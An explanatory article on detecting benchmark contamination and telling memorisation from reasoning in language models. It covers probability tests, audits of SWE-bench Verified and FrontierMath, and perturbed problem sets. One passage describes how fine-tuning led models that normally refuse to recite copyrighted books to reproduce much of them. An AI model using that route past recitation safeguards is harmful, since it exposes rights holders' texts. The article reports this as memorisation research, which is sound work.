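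Oren and colleagues found little sign of contamination when they applied the test to public models such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on a set of school science questions, which they warn is borderline given how many tests they ran. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to benchmarks in many languages and flagged versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral that had been fine-tuned to follow instructions. The only model it did not flag was Gemma before this tuning, so the test files may have entered Gemma's data during that tuning.

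The order test's logic is unusually clear, but the test can show only that a model trained on a file, not that the model remembers the answer to any particular question. It misses reworded questions, and it would also miss a file that the developer shuffled before training, because the model would have no preferred order to detect. The test also assumes that the published order is arbitrary. Oren and colleagues set aside 14 of the smaller files that make up MMLU because the test flagged them even for models that could not have seen them.

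Membership inference tests whether a single text was in the training data. One popular method, Min-K% Prob, assumes that an unseen text is more likely to contain a few words to which the model assigns very low probabilities, according to the survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (2025). The tester takes the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, averages their log probabilities, and classifies the text as training data if the average is above a chosen threshold. For example, suppose two questions have 20 tokens each and k is 10, so the tester uses the two least probable tokens from each. If those tokens have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04 in the first question, their average natural logarithm is about −3.9. If they have probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.001 in the second, the average is about −8.1. With a threshold of −6, the tester would label the first question as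 seen and the second as unseen.

Even a newly written bath sum looks familiar if it uses stock phrases ("How long do they take together?"), because it contains no surprising words. A strangely worded problem that appeared once among trillions of training tokens may still look new. Choosing the threshold is also difficult, because testers need examples of texts that were and were not in the training data, and *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) notes that these can be hard to obtain.

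In practice, the method can do little better than guessing. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) reports results for Llemr, a model for clinical use. The measure is the chance that the method gives a random training text a higher score than a random unseen text, so guessing would give 0.5. Min-K% Prob reached about 0.51, and a refined version reached 0.55 at best. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the unseen texts, the method caught only about 1% of the training texts.

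Other methods do better. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) found that LiRA, which compares the model under test with other models trained for the purpose, can easily beat guessing. But the paper also reports that such methods often need too much computing power to run at the scale of a pretrained language model. An outsider who wants to know whether one lemma was in a commercial system's training data would not have the resources to train comparable systems with and without it.

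### When only the answers are available

Many commercial services return text without probabilities, but a tester can still give a model the first half of a benchmark question and see whether it produces the second half word for word. Yang and colleagues warn that neither result proves whether the model trained on the question. A model may complete a predictable question it has never seen, and a model that trained on a reworded version won't reproduce the original.

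The makers of a benchmark can get much better evidence that a model trained on it if they prepare before releasing it. *DyePack* describes a method in which they add specially marked questions to the file and choose the expected answers at random, so a model that never trained on the file can match them only by luck. With five different markers and four possible answers for each, for example, such a model would match all five about once in 1,024 tries. The makers can therefore calculate in advance the risk of wrongly concluding that a model trained on the file, but they can't add markers to copies that are already on the web.

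For older benchmarks, testers have to look for indirect signs that the test was in the training data. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, looked for several such signs for MMLU. They first searched the web for 513 questions, nine from each subject, and flagged the 13.8% for which the results contained both the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. This showed that many of the questions are easy to find online, but not that any model had learned them.

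They then took 100 other questions from six subjects and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in two ways. The paraphrase used different words. The indirect version replaced key names with descriptions, so that a question might refer to the author of *Macbeth* without naming Shakespeare. The correct answer stayed the same, unlike in the altered maths problems that later sections discuss. Six models answered all three versions, with these percentages correct:

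| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8 | 67.7 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9 | 46.9 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2 | 33.3 | 26.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7 | 57.3 | 61.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1 | 63.5 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3 | 69.8 | 68.8 |
| Average | 61.5 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The average score fell by 5.1 points on the paraphrased questions and 7.0 points on the indirect versions. In law and ethics, it fell by 19.8 points on the indirect versions. Reddy M and Karmakar conclude that a meaningful part of MMLU performance reflects familiarity with the wording.

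That conclusion may be right, but the experiment doesn't establish it. There were only about 17 questions per subject, so a fall of 19.8 points amounts to three or four questions. An indirect version is also harder for a solver that hasn't memorized the original, because it has to work out who the author of *Macbeth* is before starting on the question. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and also gained most from them, perhaps because they were in its own phrasing. The figures are also inconsistent. The average score on the original questions is 61.5% when calculated by model but 66.0% when calculated by subject, and with the second figure the average drop would be 11.5 points. The experiment needed a control group of newly written questions, reworded in the same way. If scores on those fell just as much, familiarity with the original questions could not explain the drop.

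Reddy M and Karmakar also hid parts of all 513 questions and asked the models to restore them. In one version, they hid a wrong answer option and told the model which option was correct. In the other, they hid the longest word in the question. They flagged a question if the model recovered at least half of the hidden option or exactly the right word. On average, they flagged 72.5% of questions. They compare this with a chance rate close to zero, but people who had never seen the test would do far better than chance, because they could often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence. And if the options were "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and one that was hidden, anyone could work out that the hidden one was "False, True".

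DeepSeek-R1 scored 29.2% on the original questions, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It restored no hidden word or option exactly, yet it recovered more of the options in part than any other model. Reddy M and Karmakar infer that R1 had stored the benchmark's ideas without its wording. A scoring error would explain the results at least as well, because R1 writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, and a scoring program that misread those would find few exact answers and many overlapping words.

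A model that fails to recite a text may still have learned it. Developers train their models to refuse requests for long passages of copyrighted books, and some also filter the output. When Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 81 such books, its output never matched more than 26 words in a row. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on other texts, and the models reproduced as much as 85% to 90% of some books, with single passages of more than 460 words. The models must have learned these books before the fine-tuning.

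The percentages need careful interpretation because they count every matching run of five or more words and combine 100 attempts at each excerpt. Most of the matched text was in runs of five to nine words, and much less was in long passages. But a match of 460 consecutive words from a novel could not happen by chance. Liu and colleagues also compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The version with only pretraining reproduced most of a book, while the version that Meta had trained to follow instructions reproduced little of it. So when a commercial model cannot complete a test question, the question may still have been in its training data, because later training may have made the model less likely to reproduce it.

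### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

Evidence of this kind was one reason OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped to create. The benchmark consists of 500 real faults in open-source Python software. The model receives a description of a fault and the code as it stood before the repair, and has to write a fix. Hidden tests then check whether the fix works. The original repairs are public because the software is open source. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gives two reasons for the decision: models had seen some of the answers, and some of the tests were faulty.

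To check whether models had seen the tasks in training, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the original repair and the hidden tests, and had 15 turns to get the other model to reproduce anything it had memorized. Another model checked that GPT-5's questions had not given too much away. All three models reproduced the original repair or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word. OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 tasks each model had seen in training, so the audit cannot show how much of any score was due to memorization.

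The search for faulty tests covered 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious defects in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a particular name for a function. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned, and the remaining 5.1% had other defects. The 82 defective tasks found make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If all 82 were impossible to solve honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

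Exposure raises scores and faulty tests lower them, but these effects also interact. If a test demands a detail that the task description omits, a model working from the description alone will almost always fail, while a model that has memorized the original fix can pass easily. OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's engineers considered almost impossible. One task required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description did not mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that the setting had been added to the software in about version 4.1. This information apparently came from the software's release notes, which describe changes made after the task's starting point. As benchmark scores approach the highest level a model can reach without such memorized information, further gains increasingly depend on it.

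OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same questioning had revealed fewer and milder cases of exposure there, and no model had reproduced a complete repair. But in a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. The research organisation Epoch AI now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*.

### Tracing an answer to its sources

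Even a perfect search only finds what a model could have used, so training-data attribution tries to estimate what it actually used. The quickest tools only find matching text. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its Olmo models, highlights passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in the training data, and shows the documents that contain them. This helps to spot quotations, but a shared phrase may be a coincidence, and the tool misses ideas that the model has put into its own words.

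Influence functions come closer to showing whether a document caused the model's answer. Testing this directly would mean removing the document from the training data, retraining the model from scratch, and seeing whether its answer changed, which is infeasible for millions of documents. An influence function instead estimates the result from the finished model. Roughly, a document scores high if it pushed the model's internal numbers during training in a direction that would make the answer more likely. The researcher then reads the highest-scoring documents. Yang and colleagues judged the technique impractical for detecting contamination because it takes so much computation and requires both the model and its training data.

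Searching a sample of the training data is feasible. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used influence functions on two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 2.5 billion tokens from their pretraining data. They compared factual questions with simple mathematical reasoning questions. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and each question depended on a largely separate set of documents. For reasoning questions, the most influential documents usually contained neither the answer nor the intermediate results. Many of them demonstrated a method, for instance with a formula or code. The same document tended to be influential for many reasoning questions of the same type.

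In the bath sum, a model might correctly answer that two taps, which take 3 and 6 hours to fill the bath separately, take 2 hours together. If the training document that most influenced this answer is a forum post that states the same problem and its answer, the model may have recalled the answer. If the document is instead a textbook page that explains how to add rates, the model still had to recognise that the method applied, insert the right numbers and carry out the calculation, which is what a teacher wants pupils to learn.

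But the textbook page would count against a claim that the model had invented the method. That hardly matters in a school test. If a mathematical discovery is interesting only for its new technique, though, finding that technique in an influential document would be a serious problem, even if the document never mentions the theorem.

An attribution score can't always show which case applies. Ruis and colleagues examined only a sample of the pretraining data, so an answer could have been in a document outside it. Scores can also miss a method that many documents repeat. If a thousand pages explain how to add rates, removing any one of them would hardly change the model, so each may get a low score even though the model learned the method from them together. A tester could then read all the top-ranked documents without finding the source of the idea.

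## Changing familiar problems to see whether success survives

When testers cannot trace an answer to its source, they can compare the model's score on familiar problems with its score on altered versions that need the same skill. If a pupil can solve an arithmetic problem with its original numbers but not with new ones, the teacher suspects that the pupil memorized the answer without learning the method. This reasoning holds only if the model has never seen the altered versions and they are no harder than the originals. Most disputes about these experiments concern one of those two conditions.

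### How to read a gap between two scores

Suppose a model answers 90% of 1,000 old questions correctly and 84% of 1,000 new ones. The gap is 6 points, but another 2,000 questions of the same kinds would have given a slightly different figure. The standard error, which measures how much the gap varies by chance, is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 1,000 + 0.84 × 0.16 / 1,000) ≈ 0.015

or 1.5 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so it runs from about 3 to 9 points, and chance alone is an unlikely explanation. With only 100 questions in each set, the same scores would give an interval from about −3 to 15, and there might be no real gap at all.

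If each new question is an altered copy of an old one, the tester can compare the results pair by pair. Suppose the model solves only the old version in 80 pairs and only the new version in 20. The gap is still 6 points, but the other 900 pairs cancel out because the model gets the same result on both versions, and the interval narrows to about 4 to 8 points.

Even a gap too large to be chance may not come from memory, because the new questions may be harder. To check this, the tester needs a comparison group that has seen neither set, such as people or a model trained before the old questions came out. Suppose an older model scores 60% on the old questions and 55% on the new ones. Its 5-point drop must come from difficulty, which leaves only 1 of the 6 points for familiarity. That 1 point depends on four uncertain scores, so its interval is wide, from about −4 to 6. A 5-point drop also may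 not mean the same for a model at 60% as for a model at 90%. The best comparison group would be as able as the model under test, but models old enough not to have seen the questions seldom are.

### New school sums

GSM-8K, the benchmark of school maths, has been public since 2021. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built a new equivalent called GSM1k. They paid people to write problems without help from any language model. Each writer saw three GSM-8K problems and wrote a new one that took the same number of steps. A second person solved it, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,205 passed this and later checks, the last of which made the answers similar in magnitude to those in GSM-8K.

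The team checked more carefully than most that the new problems were as hard as the old ones. When 19 people tried to pick the one new problem out of a group of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 other people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones, so the new set may be slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two models trained only on data from before GSM-8K, also did about equally well on both sets. This last check is weak because models of that age could solve so few word problems that a difference would be hard to detect.

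Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and those of the French company Mistral did worse on them at almost every size. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Even the models with large drops could solve problems they had never seen. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, so memorisation inflated its score but did not account for most of it.

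Exposure to the test questions is only part of the explanation. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM-8K tended to have larger gaps, but the correlation was modest (0.36). Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but assigned the text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it learned what GSM-8K solutions look like from synthetic training data, without being trained on the questions themselves. Developers can also produce a gap by collecting training problems that resemble the benchmark, or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on it.

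There are two possible reasons the leading models showed no gap. They may have learned arithmetic well enough that seeing the test questions made no difference, or their developers may have removed those questions from the training data more carefully. The team leans towards the first explanation because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap, and a company would probably not clean the data for just one model.

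These tests date from April to July 2024, and every model involved has since had successors. Rerunning GSM1k now would reveal less because the best models already scored above 95% on GSM-8K in June 2024, which leaves little room for a gap between the two scores. The team also committed to publishing GSM1k by June 2025, and a model trained after publication may have seen both sets.

Writing new problems by hand is slow. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM-8K questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. A program filled in each template 50 times, producing 50 versions of the 100-question test. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original questions was towards the upper end of the scores on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names, which had little effect. The overall drop was negligible for GPT-4o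 and Llama 3 8B.

Chance alone could produce the spread in scores between versions, so the spread is no sign of memorisation. The best and worst scores of Gemma2-9B, a small Google model, were more than 12 points apart, and those of Phi-3.5-mini about 15. Mirzadeh and colleagues also emphasise this spread, arguing that a pupil who understood the mathematics would not vary so much. But if a solver had an 80% chance of getting any question right, whatever its names and numbers, its score on 100 questions would have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such tests would typically be about 18 points apart.

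The lower scores on the new versions are better evidence, although all 25 models answered the same 100 original problems. If the originals happened to have easier numbers than the replacements, every model would tend to score lower on the new versions. The team kept the new numbers in similar ranges to limit this problem, but a comparison group that had never seen GSM-8K would have made the evidence more convincing.

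Two further experiments made the questions longer. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. The longest version adds a third rate of $0.30 after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills above $10, which brings the cost to $18. Scores fell with each added clause, but the longer problem is harder for anyone, so the drop is not evidence for or against recall.

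The other experiment added an irrelevant clause to each problem. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. He still has 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the small ones and answered 185. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by more than 65 points on such questions, and the stronger o1-preview's also fell considerably. Several models did no better when shown eight worked solutions to the same question without the irrelevant clause. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to turn every statement into an operation because their training problems contained only useful information. That seems plausible, but schools also teach this habit, and without a human comparison we cannot tell how unusual the mistake is.

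### Familiar tasks under different rules

A larger change keeps the task but alters an assumption behind it. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) calls the altered versions counterfactual tasks. Addition is the simplest example. In ordinary base 10, 27 + 62 = 89. In base 9, there is no digit 9, and each place is worth nine times the one to its right. In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 makes nine, so one writes 0 and carries 1. In the next column, 2 + 6 + 1 also makes nine, so the answer is 100. Children learn the same procedure at school, but examples of it on the web are much rarer in base 9 than in base 10.

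According to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), the study used 11 such tasks and tested GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2, an earlier Google model. All did substantially worse under the altered rules. In most cases they still did better than chance, which suggests they had part of the general skill. The researchers also checked whether the models understood the new rules. For base 9, a model might have to say which number comes after 8 (the answer is 10). GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did worse on the tasks, so misunderstanding the rules cannot explain most of its drop.

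People would also do worse in base 9, at least at first. An accountant who adds flawlessly in base 10 would be slow and make mistakes, but nobody would conclude that the accountant had memorised sums without understanding them. A drop under new rules shows that practice contributed to the original score. The score would have to fall to the level of guessing to show that the model had only practice to rely on, and in most of these tasks it stayed above that level.

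A dispute about letter-string analogies shows how hard it is to change one thing at a time. If *a b c* changes to *a b d*, then *i j k* should change to *i j l*, because the last letter moves forward one place in the alphabet. Webb and colleagues had credited language models with a general ability to solve such analogies. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) found that the models did worse with altered alphabets. Suppose the alphabet begins *q m a k d z*. If *q m a* changes to *q m k*, then *a k d* should change to *a k z*. The analogy is the same as before, but the solver now has to find *d* in an unfamiliar list and move forward one place.

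Webb and colleagues replied that the models failed at this counting, not at the analogy. If they are right, the drop is real but measures a skill other than analogy. A tester can separate the two by also asking the model which letter follows *d* in the new alphabet. If the model answers correctly but still fails the puzzle, it has a problem with the analogy. If it fails both, it may only be bad at finding its place in a list.

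### Chess positions that never occur

Chess positions can be made less familiar without changing the rules. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) assembled 500 positions at each of three levels of familiarity. The most familiar had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. A program generated the less familiar positions by playing ten random legal moves for each side, and discarded any that appeared in the database. It generated the least familiar by placing the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. Each model received a position as a line of text and had to name the best move.

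The most telling result is how often the models broke the rules. The table gives the percentage of illegal moves by OpenAI's models when the researchers read the answers in coordinate notation, where e2e4 means a move from square e2 to square e4:

| Model | Familiar openings | Random moves | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8 | 82.4 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4 | 28.0 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0 | 21.0 | 65.0 |
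| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.4 |

Newer models from other companies followed the same pattern at their lowest reasoning settings. In standard chess notation, Gemini 3 Flash made illegal moves 0.2% of the time in familiar openings and 51.6% of the time when pieces were placed randomly. Claude Opus 4.6's rate rose from 2.2% to 72.0%. The 72.0% is partly an artefact of a length limit, which 200 of Claude's 500 answers reached. Without those answers, the rate is 54.3%.

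Random placement makes positions less familiar, but it also puts the player to move in check more often, which leaves few legal moves. The player was in check in 54% of the randomly placed positions, compared with 0.4% of the familiar ones. Depending on the model, positions with a check account for 57% to 97% of the illegal moves with random placement. Among positions without a check, the difference is smaller but remains. GPT-4o, for example, made illegal moves in 32.7% of these positions after random moves and in 51.7% after random placement.

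Pleiss and colleagues address the objection that people also play worse in strange positions. They concede this for the quality of moves, since they had no human players to compare with. But they argue that people who know the rules will slow down in a strange position rather than start making illegal moves. They cite an experiment in which novices and experts looked for checks on boards with unfamiliar symbols and made errors less than 1% of the time. The argument is reasonable, but the people in that experiment could see a board. A fairer comparison would give people the same line of text as the models and forbid them to draw the position. Many would probably then make illegal moves too.

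The effect of reasoning can be interpreted in two ways. More reasoning reduced GPT-5's average loss per move from 56 to 9 hundredths of a pawn in familiar openings, and from 838 to 287 in positions with randomly placed pieces (an illegal move counts as 1,000). Pleiss and colleagues emphasise that the proportional improvement was smaller in the random positions, 66% against 83%, and suggest that reasoning mainly helps a model exploit what it already knows. But the share of illegal moves in the random positions also fell from 65% to about 12%. A stored answer could not have produced that improvement, because nobody had played these positions before. It looks more like the model worked out where the pieces could go, using about 17,000 tokens on each random position, five times as many as on a familiar one.

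### Unseen automata and the problem of difficulty

*Beyond Memorization* (Shelat, Raval and colleagues, 2026) reports performance drops that are among the largest in this literature and among the hardest to interpret. The study uses a standard exercise from computer science courses, in which the model gets a description of the strings to accept and has to design a finite automaton that accepts them. A finite automaton is an imaginary machine with a fixed number of states. It reads a string one letter at a time, moves between states according to a table, and accepts or rejects the string depending on the state it ends in.

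The researchers collected 90 exercises with published solutions and made 180 new ones, 60 of them by hand. For the other 120, a program built random machines and derived a description of the strings each one accepts. GPT-5.1 scored 84.2% on the published exercises and 20.7% on the new ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 85.0% to 29.3%, and Grok 4.1 from 89.5% to 59.1%. All three answered every question about the theory of automata correctly, so they did not lack the definitions.

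Chance cannot explain falls of 30 to 64 points, but difficulty could explain much of them. In one published exercise, the task is to design a machine that accepts strings of *a*s and *b*s whose third letter from the end is *a*. In a new one, the fourth letter from the end must be *a*, and *bb* cannot appear before any *a*. Checking the third letter from the end takes 8 states, because the machine has to keep track of the last three letters, and checking the fourth takes 16, though Shelat and colleagues call the change of position minor. They also rate 74 of the 180 new problems as hard, while the published exercises include standard patterns such as strings that end in *ab*. To isolate the effect of familiarity, one would compare published and new exercises that need equally large machines.

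The reported scores of 84.2%, 85.0% and 89.5% also can't come from a whole number of correct answers out of the stated 90 exercises, which suggests that the true totals were different.

Some of the failures were also easy to repair. When the researchers told Gemini to try four methods of construction, its score on the new problems rose from 29.3% to 54.0%. When they showed Grok examples of strings that its machine had handled wrongly, it corrected 85% of its failures on the easy problems. These models could therefore do much better than their first scores, and a model that can repair its machine from a few counterexamples is doing more than recalling finished solutions.

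### Training on one kind of problem and testing on another

Researchers can avoid guessing what is familiar to a model by doing the last stage of training themselves. For *OMEGA*, a study presented in 2025, Sun, Hu and colleagues built 40 problem generators in six areas of mathematics. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on sets of 1,000 generated problems, then tested it on problems that differed from the training problems in one of three ways adapted from Boden's types of creativity.

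Exploratory tests use the same method on a bigger case. For example, a model that has practised counting the rectangles in an octagon has to count them in a twelve-sided figure. A blog post by one of the team, also called *OMEGA* (Dziri, 2025), gives the average gains from training as 38 points on the practised kind of problem and 19 on somewhat harder ones. In logic puzzles, accuracy rose from 30% to 91% at the practised level and reached 83% above it. But in problems about greatest common divisors, accuracy on the hardest level stayed at 3%, even when training had included every level below it.

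Compositional tests combine two skills that the model has practised separately. For example, a model trained to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and the roots of a polynomial might have to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. Training greatly improved many of the separate skills, including a geometry task about rotated polygons that went from 13% to 69%. The combined problems typically improved by less than 6 points, although a few closely related pairs gained between 7.5 and 15.

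In transformative tests, the practised method becomes ineffective and the model has to find another. One training problem asks how many five-letter words one can form from three *c*s, two *a*s and two *t*s, which can be solved case by case. The test asks how many words of length *n* one can form from three different letters with *n* − 1 copies of each. Listing cases no longer helps, but it is easy to subtract the invalid words from the total. With unlimited copies there would be 3ⁿ words, and only the three that repeat a single letter throughout use too many copies, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3. On problems of this type, accuracy after training was often 0%. In one setting it rose by 10 points, but only because the old method still worked on some of the easier test problems. On a problem about matrices, training lowered accuracy from 70% to 40%. Training seems to have made the model rely more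 on the method it had practised.

The three kinds of test differ in how well they separate a new idea from extra work. A twelve-sided figure has 54 diagonals where an octagon has 20, so a model may know the method but lose track while applying it. Sun and colleagues saw signs of this in DeepSeek-R1, one of four stronger models that they tested without further training. Dziri reports that in about 38% of its wrong answers, R1 had found the right answer and then abandoned it. The transformative tests are better evidence about originality because their solutions can be very short, so length matters much less. Even in these tests, a method is new only relative to the 1,000 training problems. Qwen's earlier training had included a great deal of mathematics, and counting everything and subtracting the exceptions is a standard trick, so a success would not have proved that the model invented it.

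The failures also don't show what reinforcement learning can do in general, because they come from one training method and mostly from one small model. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) tested the same three kinds of generalisation with a different method, which first rewarded partial progress and later only complete success. On some families of problems that the original model had never solved in repeated attempts, the trained model suddenly went from failure to mastery. Its new strategies also worked well on harder problems and on recombined ones, which contradicts the worse compositional result in OMEGA. It still failed on transformative problems. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) lists other studies in which this kind of training carried over to new areas, such as from geometry to algebra. A model's ability to combine its skills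 therefore depends heavily on how its developers trained it. So far, models trained with either method have failed to switch to a new approach when a problem requires one, though neither study tested anything close to the strongest models of 2026.

### When the variations enter the training data

One way to answer the objection about difficulty is to change only a few small numbers in a problem. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) does this with a puzzle that asks how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has three brothers and two sisters. The answer is three, because Alice is also his sister. The researchers made four versions with different numbers, none above seven, and tested each model on each version at least 30 times.

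A model that understands the puzzle should do about equally well on all four versions. GPT-4 solved one version almost every time and another almost never. It averaged 48%, compared with 59% for GPT-4o and 51% for Claude 3 Opus, and many other models never gave a correct answer. Each version was tried at least 30 times, so chance cannot explain the gap between scores near 0% and 100%. This makes the result far stronger than the spread between versions in GSM-Symbolic. The researchers also asked easier questions about the same family, such as how many girls there are in total, which has the same answer as the original puzzle. The models did well on these, and their scores mostly stopped swinging widely between versions, so neither the arithmetic nor the family relationships had caused the failures.

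Models that reason at length before answering did better but were still uneven. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59% on a version about friends instead of siblings, although it scored 97% on MATH-500, a set of much harder competition problems. A smaller model trained on R1's output scored 94% on MATH-500 and 0.3% on the friends puzzle. Scores for OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied little between versions and averaged above 70%. The paper appeared in January 2026, but these models date from 2024 and early 2025. Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles are all much alike, so the results show that a model can fail on simple variations, but not how often it does.

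A steady score across versions of a problem is harder to interpret than an uneven one, because training on similar problems can also produce it. The researchers published the Alice puzzle in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June, solved nearly all versions of it, as well as a copy with Bob in place of Alice. It then did badly on an unpublished puzzle with a very similar structure that included both Alice and Bob. To see whether training on the puzzle could produce this pattern, the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples generated from the original template. Its score rose from about zero to nearly perfect on most versions of the Alice puzzle and increased sharply on the Bob copy, but it still failed the puzzle that included both characters.

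The experiment shows that leaked variations *could* explain Claude's results, not that they did, and a month is a short time for a puzzle to get from publication into a finished model. It also shows that new numbers offer little protection once a template is public, because a developer, or a program that writes synthetic training data, can fill in the blanks as easily as a tester can. Mirzadeh and colleagues have published their templates, and the OMEGA team has published its code and problems. If a model released since then does equally well on the old and new versions, it may have learned the general method or practised on that template.

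## Keeping the answers out of the training data

Once a test or its template is public, developers may train the next model on it, knowingly or not. Testers can try to prevent this by keeping the problems secret, or by using problems that appeared only after the model's training data ended. They can also train a new model only on old text and ask it to make a discovery that came after that text. These methods give better evidence than searching a finished model for traces of the test, but none guarantees that the answers weren't in the training data.

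### FrontierMath's secret problems

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred mathematics problems, of which Epoch AI has published only a dozen. Mathematicians wrote the problems for the benchmark, so the answers should not have been on the web for a model to learn. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. The model submits a short program that outputs its answer, which a computer can mark.

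Epoch AI announced the math benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024. When OpenAI reported a record score for its model o3 the following month, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had supported the benchmark, but not how much of it OpenAI could see. In January 2025, a LessWrong forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the arrangement, and Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gave the details. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for 50 that Epoch was still preparing, for which it would get only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known these terms.

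Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material, and a commenter on LessWrong urged it to get that in writing. Even with a written promise, OpenAI could use the problems to choose between versions of a model, or commission training problems on the same topics. Its competitors could do neither, so a comparison between companies might be unfair even if OpenAI kept its promise. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately. But he wrote that Epoch could not vouch for it before testing the model on held-out problems, as The Decoder reported in *openai quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

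Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives several reasons other than a leak why OpenAI's scores for its own models can differ from Epoch's. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, used more computing time, or tested on an earlier set of 180 problems where Epoch used 290. A gap between the two scores is therefore poor evidence of a leak. Comparing one model's results on the problems OpenAI could see and the problems OpenAI could not see is more informative.

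Epoch's figures for Tier 4, a later set of 50 especially hard problems, allow such a comparison. Two of the 50 are public. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* states that OpenAI had the problems and solutions for 28 of the other 48, while Epoch held out both for the remaining 20. Over two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 held-out problems (25%) and three of the 28 that OpenAI had (11%), the opposite of what a leak would produce. But with so few problems, the 95% interval for the difference is wide, from about 37 points in favour of the held-out problems to about 8 points in favour of the others, so OpenAI's access could still have given the model a small advantage. The comparison also assumes that the two groups were equally hard.

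Secrecy has another cost, which is that few people can look for mistakes. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that a review with the help of AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed in June. Epoch had repaired 135 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the original 350. In Tier 4 it repaired 12 and removed seven, leaving 43. A public benchmark with this many errors would probably have drawn complaints much sooner. (An error in a secret answer key does have one use. A model that gives the same wrong answer has either made the same mistake as the problem's author or learned the key.)

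In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* OpenAI's access to solutions can hardly explain that score. Epoch had held out 20 problems and removed seven from the whole tier, so at least 13 held-out problems should remain if Epoch kept the same division. A score of 97.6% on about 40 problems means only one failure. But by then Epoch had been running these problems on commercial models for more than a year.

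### What repeated testing gives away

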